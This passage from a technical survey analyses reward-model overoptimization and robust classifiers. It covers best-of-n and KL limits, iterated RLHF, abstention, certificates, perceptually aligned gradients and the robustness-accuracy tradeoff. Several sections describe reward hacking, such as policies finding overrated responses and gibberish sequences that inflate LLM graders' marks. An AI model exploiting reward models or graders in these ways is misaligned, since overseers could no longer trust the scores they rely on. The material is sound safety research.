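The bound needs a trustworthy value of p. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 100,000, people would have to inspect about 300,000 responses and find no errors. The bound also applies to each prompt separately, and a user can look for prompts on which p is much higher than average. If a user can ask repeatedly and keep the best answer, n has to count all the attempts.

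A developer can also select less aggressively. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses picking at random from the approved candidates, assuming candidates are independent. Suppose 10% of candidates are harmful, and the classifier approves 0.1% of the harmful ones and 95% of the safe ones. The candidate picked is then harmful about once in 8,550 cases, whether there are 10 candidates or 10,000. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates could raise the chance of a harmful pick to 9.5%, if any harmful candidates the classifier approves happen to score highest.

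Random selection doesn't help when the reference policy produces almost no safe outputs for a prompt. Nearly everything the classifier approves is then unsafe, and every extra candidate is another chance for it to approve an unsafe output. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this pattern for code. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and further attempts at the hard tasks were more likely to produce programs that passed the tests but contained bugs.

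The best amount of selection depends on the reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which more selection must eventually lower true quality, and proposes tuning the amount to hedge against this.

### Limits on the distance from a reference policy

Developers usually restrict reinforcement learning by subtracting a penalty from the reward, since there is no sample count n to limit as in best-of-n sampling. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence between the policy and the original model. This limits the average log ratio of their probabilities, which is a much weaker restriction than limiting the ratio itself. A policy can make a rare error hundreds of thousands of times more likely with only a modest increase in KL divergence.

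The table compares the highest possible error rates when p = 1 in 100,000. The third column is for best-of-n, and the fourth is for any policy with the same KL. All the figures are calculated from the definitions.

| n | KL in nats | Best-of-n | Any policy with that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.016% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.0% | 57% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 45% | 90% |

At 200 nats, a policy could produce only errors even if just one in 10^86 of the reference policy's responses was an error. These are worst cases, since real training optimizes for high scores rather than errors, but errors often score highly.

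Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a stricter measure, the average of the ratio itself:

C = average, over responses y from π, of π(y) / π₀(y)

If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is ε, its average error on the optimized policy's responses is at most √C × ε. For best-of-n, C is at most n, so the bound grows with √n. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss grows at about this rate for some problems. For comparison with the table, best-of-16 has a C of about 8, and no policy with that C can produce errors more than 0.9% of the time.

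The proposed remedy penalizes C instead of the KL divergence. The resulting policy weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, and gives no weight to responses below it. Under a KL penalty, the weight grows exponentially with the score, so one badly overrated response can dominate. In a test on school mathematics, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the new method didn't show the same decline. A developer still has to tune the penalty's strength, and the ideal value depends on ε and on how often the reference policy produces good responses, which the developer may not know.

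One can also restrict the ratio more directly. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) penalizes the share of responses that become more than M times as likely. The error rate is then at most M × p plus that share. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) caps the reward that each token can earn. With a cap of 2, GPT-4's comparisons on 300 prompts showed no reward hacking, even when the reward strongly influenced the text. Because the cap applies to each token separately, a long response can still accumulate a large ratio.

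How far should a policy be allowed to go? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the answer to the number of human comparisons, M, behind the reward model. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and a share q of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. The gain over the reference policy is then at most

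σ × √( 2 × min( KL, log(1 + 2qM) ) )

Once the KL reaches the logarithm, increasing it further cannot raise this bound. The paper's largest experiment used 300,000 comparisons over 1,000 prompts. If each comparison gives information only about its own prompt, q is 1 in 1,000 and the limit is 6.4 nats, about the KL of best-of-1,600 sampling. Doubling the data raises the limit by only 0.7 nats.

Real reward models generalize between responses, which the independence assumption rules out, so 6.4 nats is an illustration and not a recommended setting. The overall pattern has good experimental support. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, formulas of this type explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward. These experiments used best-of-n and a similar reweighting of responses, so the result may not carry over to ordinary reinforcement learning. For reinforcement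 learning, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like stopping early and gave no better quality at a given KL distance, although they suspected this was sensitive to their settings.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a more general case for limits. They consider an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes. Their conditions include that optimizing an arbitrary reward ends much worse than acting at random. Under these conditions, the agent's expected result is catastrophic unless the reward carries an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Restricting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. Real environments may not meet these conditions, and a filter that can only veto responses is far from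 a perfect maximizer. But the argument is relevant to certificates, because a certificate is computed from the classifier alone and so gives the agent no new information about what people want.

All these limits apply only to an optimizer that the developer controls. Someone typing prompts into a chat window is under no KL penalty.

### Retraining on the policy's outputs

Instead of keeping the policy near the data, developers can collect data where the policy has gone. Adversarial training of reward models uses a separate attack policy to find overrated responses beforehand, whereas iterated RLHF uses the responses that the chatbot itself has learned to write. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, each round went like this:

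1. Sample two responses from the latest policy for each of 1,000 prompts.
2. Label which response is better, using a 7-billion-parameter model in place of people.
3. Train a new reward model on the labels.
4. Run reinforcement learning against the new reward model.

After four rounds, true scores stayed positive even at distances where first-round policies had collapsed. The best results came from keeping data from all earlier rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time. Restarting matters because an overoptimized policy is hard to repair. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

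The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four whatever the settings. This is what one would expect from the coverage premise. Each round adds labelled examples in the places that the last policy reached, and the next policy optimizes against a different reward model and may go somewhere else. (The models were small, and four rounds are too few to tell whether the remainder would eventually vanish.)

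Retraining also takes a lot of labelling and computation. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) say that full retraining at every iteration takes too much computation to be practical. Their lighter method feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and updates only a small part of the reward model at each step. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot responses, this raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the updates use the responses that the reward model itself scores highest and lowest as the preferred and rejected examples, so nothing in the procedure would correct the model if it confidently overrated a harmful response.

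### Abstaining far from known data

A classifier could reject any input outside the certified balls around hand-checked examples. Every input it did label would then satisfy the coverage premise. This design works well when the input is three sensor readings, but with photographs it would reject a new picture of a street from a hand-checked example, and quite possibly the hand-checked picture itself if it were one grey level brighter.

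Practical methods abstain on weaker grounds, such as when confidence falls below a threshold tuned on a calibration sample. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a guarantee for such thresholds that depends on new inputs coming from the same source as the sample. The calibration in *RRISE* depends on the same assumption.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a guarantee without that assumption. Their attacker may submit any inputs at all and knows everything about the trained classifier h. The defender sees the whole batch of submitted inputs, without labels, before deciding which ones to reject:

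1. Search for another classifier that agrees with h on nearly all the training data but disagrees with it on many of the submitted inputs.
2. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
3. Repeat until no such classifier exists.

The procedure needs to see the whole batch because an attacker who has found a single error can submit it a thousand times, and a rule fixed in advance would accept either all the copies or none. Within the batch, the copies form a suspicious cluster. A filter that must answer each prompt immediately has no batch, though an operator could run the procedure every night and review what got through.

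The guarantee limits errors on any inputs, but it limits rejections only for inputs that resemble the training data. For other inputs,

rejection rate ≤ rejection rate on training-like data + total variation distance

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. If the distributions don't overlap, the distance is 1, and the classifier can reject everything without violating the bound. Even best-of-16 sampling can move a policy's outputs a distance of 0.78, so a classifier trained on the reference policy's responses might reject more than three quarters of the selected responses and still satisfy the theorem.

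The main theorem also assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to a known, limited family of classifiers. Goldwasser and colleagues relax this to a rule that some member of the family matches with a small error rate η, but the error and rejection rates can then be as high as about √η, which is 10% for η = 1%. Both versions of the assumption suit harm classifiers badly, because nobody knows which family contains the true rule for "harmful", or a classifier that matches it with at most 1% error.

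### Certificates for meaningful changes

The remaining remedy is to replace the ball with a region that matches how inputs vary in practice. Cullen and colleagues noted that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover a rotated photograph. But a rotation has only one parameter, the angle, so a verifier can divide the range from −10 to 10 degrees into short intervals, bound each pixel's value within each interval, and propagate those bounds through the network.

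The small network used to illustrate bound propagation had inputs a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 and a score of 0.6. Brightening adds the same positive amount t to both inputs and raises the score to 0.6 + 2t, so the label stays "pedestrian" however large t is. A certificate that allows a and b to change separately can't extend as far as 0.3, because lowering b by 0.3 brings the score to zero.

Verification takes more computation as more parameters change together. With 100 intervals each for rotation, horizontal shift, vertical shift, zoom and brightness, there are 10 billion combinations to verify for one image. Better bounds allow wider intervals and reduce this number, but someone still has to list the changes in advance. These five parameters don't cover a pedestrian opening an umbrella, for example, and an optimizer can use changes that aren't on the list.

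Certificates of this kind also start from a given input, so they still need reference images, though they cover a larger region around each one. They work best where physics restricts how inputs vary, as with a camera at a fixed height on a car. Rewording has no parameter comparable to an angle, and a list of approved paraphrases would have the same weakness as the synonym lists in the early certificates for text.

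## Optimizing inputs against a robust classifier: perceptually aligned gradients

Most inputs that an optimizer can reach lie outside every certified ball. A robust classifier may still behave better on these inputs than an ordinary one. The evidence comes from experiments that used gradient ascent to optimize images.

### Gradient ascent on the pixels

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Start from a photograph and choose a class, such as "dog".
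2. Compute the gradient of the "dog" score with respect to every colour value.
3. Move the image a short distance in the direction that raises the score.
4. If the image is now more than ε away from the original, pull it back to that distance. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually dozens or hundreds of times.

This is the PGD search from adversarial training, but with a chosen class and a much larger ε. An ordinary network soon labels the picture "dog" with near certainty, although a person sees only the original photograph with some grain. With an adversarially trained network, the picture starts to look like a dog. Researchers say such a network has perceptually aligned gradients.

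Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, reported the effect on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet. They changed each image to raise the loss, without choosing which wrong class it should move towards. For adversarially trained networks, the results often looked like real examples of the wrong class. The changes were far larger than those used in training. On the ImageNet photographs, the l2 limit was 40, compared with 1 in training. Tsipras and colleagues note that nobody could train against changes of 40, because they can turn an image into a true example of another class.

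The grain comes from adding up many tiny effects. Suppose a raw score depends on each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image with a weight of 0.01, positive or negative. Moving every value by one grey level in the favourable direction is invisible to people but raises the score by 150,528 × 0.01/255 ≈ 5.9. The change has an l2 size of about 1.5, so a network trained against changes of size 3 would do badly if it relied on such a pattern. Tsipras and colleagues similarly explain that people ignore small pixel changes, so a network that learns to ignore them too has to rely on features that people can see.

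### Generating and editing images with one classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this effect to generate images. They trained a standard architecture, ResNet-50, on ImageNet against l2 changes of up to 3. To generate an image of a class, they drew a blurry seed from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of that class, then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent, staying within an l2 distance of 40 from the seed. A change of 40 is equivalent to moving every colour value by about 26 grey levels.

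With small changes to the objective, the same method also edits images. To fill a blanked-out patch, for instance, it minimizes

loss for the correct class + λ × size of the change outside the patch

Optimizing inputs against robust classifiers also turned sketches into photograph-like pictures and images of horses into images of zebras. It could enlarge small photographs too, but the results scored barely higher than ordinary interpolation on a standard measure of fidelity to the original (21.53 against 21.30 decibels).

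The two quality scores for the generated ImageNet pictures disagree sharply. BigGAN was a leading image generator at the time.

| Images | Inception Score (higher is better) | Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real training photographs | 331.9 | – |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |

The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier labels each picture confidently and the labels vary across the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of the generated pictures with those of real ones. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the separate classifier is overconfident about their pictures because they are in effect adversarial examples, which often work on other networks too. The pictures therefore probably scored too high on a network that had played no part in the optimization, and the same could happen whenever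 someone uses a second classifier to check an optimizer's output.

The robust ImageNet network labelled only 45% of photographs correctly, so a classifier can have well-aligned gradients and still make many mistakes.

In one experiment, a network trained to tell horses from zebras despite l-infinity changes to the images failed to produce plausible horses. It appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, which is visible to people but is the wrong feature for identifying a horse. Santurkar and colleagues think the task was so simple that the network could succeed by using the background, and they expect richer datasets to solve the problem.

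### The effect under randomized smoothing

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used randomized smoothing to test whether aligned gradients are specific to adversarial training. Their base classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, with σ = 0.5. The gradient of an average over all possible noise can't be computed exactly, so they averaged the gradients of 20 noisy copies at each step. The search again stayed within a distance of 40.

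The images took on features of the chosen class, much as they had with adversarial training. At a noise level of σ = 1, the search tended to produce one coherent object, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered features across the picture. Many of the images that Kaur and colleagues generated from seeds made no sense as a whole. A picture of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes.

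With 100,000 copies at σ = 0.5, the largest radius that can be certified is 1.91, which requires a unanimous vote. These images could be about 21 times that far from their starting points, and the smoothing theorem doesn't predict how they will look. The alignment is an observed pattern, and a different search might find exceptions.

### Training for aligned gradients

If robustness brings aligned gradients, do aligned gradients bring robustness? Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers for alignment alone, without showing them any altered images. Their loss function was

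ordinary classification loss + λ × sum over all classes of (1 − cosine of the angle between the classifier's gradient and a target direction)

The target direction should show how to make the image look more like the class in question. Two crude choices are the direction from the current image to an arbitrary training image of that class and the direction to the average image of the class. The most principled choice uses a diffusion model, which estimates how to alter a noisy image to make it more probable. Ganz and colleagues ran the model once with the class name and once without. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two estimates is the direction that makes the class more probable.

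They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. These are the accuracies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack, l2 size 0.5 | Attack, l-infinity size 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Aligned to one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned to class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned to a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
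| Adversarial, l2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Adversarial training did better than gradient alignment against the kind and size of attack it had trained on. But when the l2 attack doubled in size to 1.0, the classifier aligned to a diffusion model had 30.43% accuracy, compared with 18.81% for the l2-trained one. A larger λ gave better-aligned gradients and more robustness. On a vision transformer trained from scratch, alignment to the diffusion model gave 61.02% accuracy under the l2 attack of size 0.5, compared with 42.99% for l2 adversarial training, and it was also more accurate on unaltered images.

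The gain in robustness is large and appears on several datasets. It is less certain that perceptual alignment explains the gain, because Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by eye and because using one arbitrary picture per class produced most of the gain against l2 attacks. The direction from a photograph to an unrelated picture of a frog probably doesn't capture how people recognize frogs. Part of the gain may come from making the gradients regular, whatever direction they point in.

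### Robustness on and off the data manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the most developed explanation. It starts from the common assumption that natural images lie on a thin curved surface, the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A small step along this surface leads to another natural image, such as the same dog with its head turned slightly, while a step off it adds something like static.

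At any natural image, we can split the gradient of a score f into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it, written ∇off. Small noise u changes the score by approximately ∇f·u. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². If we keep only the perpendicular part of the noise, it is σ²‖∇off‖². Dividing one by the other gives

(average squared change from off-manifold noise) / (average squared change from all noise) = ‖∇off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

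The left side measures the classifier's sensitivity to off-manifold noise relative to its overall sensitivity. The right side measures how much of the gradient points off the manifold. For small noise, then, off-manifold robustness and alignment of the gradient with the manifold are the same property. If a gradient has length 3 along the manifold and length 1 perpendicular to it, both sides equal 0.1.

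The next part of the argument concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, an ideal classifier that gives every label its true probability p(y|x). Bayes' rule gives its gradient:

∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x|y) − average of ∇ log p(x|j) over all classes j, weighted by p(j|x)

Suppose a classifier must tell cats from dogs, and both appear in front of the same variety of sofas and lawns. The background contributes equally to both terms and cancels, which leaves only the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore say that the gradient lies on a narrower surface, the signal manifold, and propose that people perceive a gradient as aligned exactly when it lies on this manifold.

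Robust training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of direction, but it affects them differently. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart, so reducing it raises the classification loss. Sensitivity to static doesn't improve accuracy on natural images, so training can remove it without raising that loss.

This predicts that training for ever more robustness should first help alignment and then hurt it. They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, randomized smoothing and a penalty on large gradients. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, estimated the surface. To measure alignment, they compared each gradient with the corresponding direction from a diffusion model, using a similarity measure that agrees well with human judgement. All three training methods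 gave the same pattern:

- **Weak robustness.** The classifier is accurate, but its gradients look like noise.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** Sensitivity off the manifold has fallen while sensitivity along it has hardly changed. Accuracy is still good and alignment peaks.
- **Excessive robustness.** Sensitivity along the manifold falls too. Accuracy drops steeply and the gradients lose their alignment.

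The constant classifier that Cullen and colleagues described is the extreme case of excessive robustness, since its gradient is zero and gives an optimizer no direction. Srinivas and colleagues recommend not exceeding the robustness of the Bayes-optimal classifier. This is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody knows how robust that classifier is for real images.

They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness, and that a diffusion model is only a proxy for the ideal classifier. Their definition of "signal" also matters for specifications, because it includes anything in the image that predicts the label in the data. If most horses in a dataset stand under a blue sky and most zebras don't, the sky is part of the signal. Under their theory, following even the Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient toward "horse" could then turn the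 sky blue.

### Noise that outscores real photographs

The early experiments started from photographs or from seeds that already had the colours of the class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from pure random noise and ran gradient ascent until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. They tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all of them robust to some degree. For four of these, they display one result for each of the ten classes:

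| Accuracy under attack (l-infinity size 8/255) | Classes with a recognizable picture |
|---|---|
| 0% | none |
| 43.21% | none |
| 60.04% | dog, horse |
| 71.07% | dog, horse, deer |

Even with the most robust of the four, seven of the ten pictures were unrecognizable. Robust networks typically assign a probability of only 60% to 70% to test photographs they label correctly. Maximizing the score would therefore favor these noise-like images over ordinary photographs of the class.

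Salvatore and colleagues also estimated how many independent ways the high-scoring images vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the images along their principal directions, the measure is

(sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²)

This measure equals 10 if the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in others. Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class have a value of about 10. For the high-scoring images, the value was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 with an ordinary network, and still about 250 with the most robust ones. Salvatore and colleagues infer that these networks confidently accept exponentially more images than people would.

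The figure of 3,060 is partly a result of the method. An ordinary network needs only a tiny change to label random noise "cat", so the final images are nearly the same as the starting noise, which varies in every direction. A safer claim is that almost any noise image has a "cat" image close to it. Robust networks did much better on this measure because the search had to move much further from the starting noise.

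It is unclear why these images look so much worse than those of Santurkar and colleagues. The starting points differ, but so do the image sizes, the stopping rules and, for many of the networks, the norm used in training. If the starting point is the main cause, then robust training makes an optimizer produce visible features only from a reasonable starting point, which an operator can't count on.

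### Robust classifiers as guides for image generators

A robust classifier is a better target when something else keeps the images natural. A diffusion model can do this while the classifier nudges the image towards a higher class score at each denoising step. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) replaced the usual classifier with an adversarially trained one and got better images. Limits on policy drift work similarly, with a reference model keeping the output plausible while the reward supplies a direction.

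*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) also uses a robust classifier for guidance, and gives a reason for distrusting ordinary ones. It cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class's raw score changes the gradient of each raw score but leaves the probabilities the same. Good test results therefore don't show that a classifier's gradients are meaningful. This particular trick would still work on the raw scores of a robust classifier, because adversarial training constrains the gradients that the attack follows, and those depend only on the probabilities.

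Robust networks can also measure how similar two images are. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applied adversarial training to versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. For one version, average agreement with human similarity judgements rose from 85.1% to 91.0% without an attack, and from 0% to 79.1% under an l-infinity attack. It is encouraging that adversarial training improved agreement even without an attack.

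*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses such networks to explain the decisions of a separate classifier. Its method searches for a path from a given image to a similar one with a different label, and measures the path's length with the robust networks so that the changes stay meaningful. Keeping these networks separate from the classifier under examination would be sensible for specifications too, although Santurkar and colleagues' Inception Scores show that it gives only partial protection.

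Strong robustness isn't always necessary for these uses. *MAGIC* (2022) generates images with a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against only small changes so that it keeps high accuracy.

### A robust classifier as an optimization target

These works study image generation and recognition, so what follows for safety specifications is inference.

The main benefit of perceptually aligned gradients is that they make it harder to get a "safe" label for an unsafe input. Suppose an optimizer is altering an image of a street with a pedestrian to get the label "clear". Against an ordinary classifier, adding faint noise is enough. If the classifier has well-aligned gradients, gradient ascent tends to remove the visible pedestrian instead, which makes the label correct. This helps most against an attacker whose input must stay harmful to be useful, because the changes that raise the "safe" score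 also tend to remove the harmful content.

That benefit depends on whether the classifier has learned what makes an image safe. "Dog" and "solar dish" name things that a picture can contain, whereas "clear" and "safe" mainly mean that something is absent. A classifier could learn that empty streets tend to be sunlit, and gradient ascent might then brighten the road without removing the pedestrian. The horse classifier's blue sky was the same kind of error.

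Optimizing against a classifier can also produce exaggerated examples, because the score measures the classifier's confidence in a class, not how good or realistic an example is. Several overlapping dishes may well be stronger evidence for "solar dish" than one. An optimizer that stops at a threshold is less likely to exaggerate than one that keeps raising the score, so a robust classifier is probably safer as a filter than as a reward.

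Perceptually aligned gradients matter most when the optimizer follows them. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning on a model's outputs don't use the classifier's input gradients. Their results depend on which reachable inputs score highest, and a few of those may be bad even if the gradients at ordinary inputs look sensible.

Finally, errors that look right are harder for people to catch. Reviewers can easily dismiss static labelled "pedestrian", but they have to look more closely at a picture with plausible limbs and shadows. Suppose an optimizer gets 1,000 bad images past an ordinary classifier, and reviewers catch 99% of them because they look like static, leaving 10. If a robust classifier lets through only 100, but reviewers catch 60% because the images look plausible, 40 remain. These figures are invented, and others could easily favour the robust classifier. But a lower error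 rate doesn't guarantee a safer result when people make the final check.

### Evidence for text

All the experiments above optimized images. For language models, Salvatore and colleagues conjecture that there are probably exponentially many gibberish sequences after which a model would confidently predict any given next token. They cite Yamamura and Ganguli (2024), who used such sequences to get better marks from language models acting as graders. This suggests that ordinary language models have the same weakness as ordinary image classifiers, but it does not suggest that robust training fixes it.

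The studies of reward models give indirect evidence. Chatbots trained against Bukharin and colleagues' adversarially trained reward model kept improving for longer. This could be because higher scores had come to require better responses, or because the remaining errors were harder to find. Natural-sounding word swaps still fooled Tamber and colleagues' reward model nearly every time after combined training. The attack was designed to produce fluent errors, but its success shows that a reward model can become more resistant to cruder edits and still give high scores to text that reads well but is wrong.

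The image experiment is hard to reproduce directly in text because gradient ascent on embeddings usually ends at vectors that match no token. One could instead search over real tokens, or train a language model to rewrite harmful responses to raise a harm classifier's "safe" score. One could do this with an ordinary classifier and with an adversarially trained one, then have people judge whether the responses had become less harmful. If the harmful instructions disappeared only with the adversarially trained classifier, that would be good evidence of perceptual alignment in text. If the instructions stayed and the rewriting only added a polite warning, the classifier would have learned a feature that merely correlates with safety, like the blue sky in the image case.

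## The tradeoff between robustness and accuracy

A robust classifier usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs than one without any defence, which matters a great deal if its labels serve as the specification. Tsipras and colleagues measured this cost on CIFAR-10 by training the same network design against l-infinity changes of increasing size:

| Trained against changes of | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack of that size |
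|---|---|---|
| None | 92.20% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

The ordinary network scored below 1% under all three attacks, so robust training raised accuracy under attack far more than it lowered accuracy on unaltered images. But a car's camera is rarely attacked, and the lower accuracy applies to all the unaltered images it records. Researchers disagree about whether the loss in accuracy is a fault of current training methods or follows from the task itself.

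### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which no training method can avoid the loss. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of n weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

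With p = 0.95, n = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. Each then has a mean of −0.03y, exactly as if the input belonged to the other class, and the average is right only 0.1% of the time. The same change hardly affects the strong feature, whose two values are 2 apart.

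The theorem covers every possible classifier. If accuracy on unaltered inputs is at least 1 − d, then

accuracy under attack ≤ d × p/(1 − p)

For p = 0.95 and d = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 19 = 19%. Counting 10,000 inputs shows why:

1. In 500 of them, the strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 100 errors, so even if they all fall here, it gets at least 80% of these 500 right by following the weak features.
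2. The attack makes the weak features wrong in all 10,000 inputs. In 9,500 of them the strong feature is still right, so the input looks just like an unaltered member of the other class with a wrong strong feature.
3. The classifier follows the weak features in at least 80% of such cases. It is therefore right about at most 20% of the 9,500, or 1,900 inputs.
4. In the other 500, every kind of feature now indicates the wrong class. A classifier that has used up its errors in step 1 gets none of these right.

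That leaves 1,900 out of 10,000. Distributing the 100 errors differently only lowers the total.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. A classifier that is 96% accurate without the attack can be at most 76% accurate under it, and this limit drops by 19 percentage points for each further point of accuracy without the attack. More data can't raise the limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

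### Distances between image classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image classes don't overlap as the two classes in this task do. They call a dataset r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. These are their l-infinity measurements on training images, with the ratio calculated from the other two columns:

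| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

A handful of duplicate or very noisy images were set aside from the last two datasets. A classifier that is both accurate and robust exists if the smallest distance between images of different classes is more than twice the size of the attack. This classifier gives each image the label of the class with the nearest member. Let r be half the smallest distance between classes. If a picture of a dog moves by less than r, it is still within r of the dogs and more than r from every other class, so the label stays "dog". On CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or 27 grey levels, while the usual attack changes each pixel by at most 8 levels.

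The measurements are limited evidence, because sampled inputs from different classes can be far apart even when the classes themselves overlap. Suppose 50,000 inputs were drawn from the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, which has 10,000 weak features. Random noise would almost certainly put any two inputs from different classes more than 4 apart in at least one feature, while an attacker needs to change each feature by only 0.06. The sample would therefore pass the separation test, even though, by their theorem, no classifier is both accurate and robust on new inputs.

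Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies to whole classes, while they measured only samples. They still expect high robust accuracy on the test sets, because close pairs from different classes seem to be rare. Human vision may be better evidence, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) cites it as proof that classification can be both accurate and robust for many image tasks.

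### Limited data, model capacity and loose bounds

Although such a classifier exists, training may not find it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network resisted attack on about 93% of the training images but only 43.5% of the test images, so its robustness generalized poorly. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% for one variant of adversarial training without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. For the standard version, it made almost no difference under attack.

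*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* constructs tasks in which a simple linear classifier can reach 100% accuracy and a classifier with 100% robust accuracy also exists. The robust classifier could still be infeasible to learn. Suppose, for example, that a faint feature always gives the right label, and that 30 robust yes-or-no features together also determine it by some arbitrary rule. A few examples are enough to learn the faint feature, but the rule has more than a billion entries, and each training example reveals only one of them.

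Certified networks have often underfit their training data. Hu and colleagues note that earlier Lipschitz networks failed to fit even small training sets such as CIFAR-100, and that most had no more than 32 million parameters. Mangal and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Leino that suggests why size matters. For any separated classes, some function has an exact Lipschitz certificate, meaning that the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. But an ordinary network builds its scores from linear pieces, and it needs more of them to match that distance everywhere than to place the boundary correctly.

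Loose bounds lower certified accuracy. They can also restrict the network more than robustness requires if it is trained to make inputs pass the verifier. Leino's function would avoid both problems, though nobody has shown that it is practical to learn.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that, for classifiers that can take any shape, training against changes of size ε moves the decision boundary away from the ideal one by at most an amount proportional to ε or √ε, depending on how smooth the ideal boundary is. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training can lower ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data. These results are compatible because the first limits the loss and the second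 shows that it need not be zero. Gaussian classes also overlap, so separation doesn't apply to them.

### The current gap

Recent progress has narrowed the gap between accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy for small changes. For Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the gap is 11 percentage points at an l2 radius of 0.14 but 37 points at 0.42. On ImageNet at radius 1, it is 19 points for their network and 15 for Hedayatnia and colleagues' smoothed classifier.

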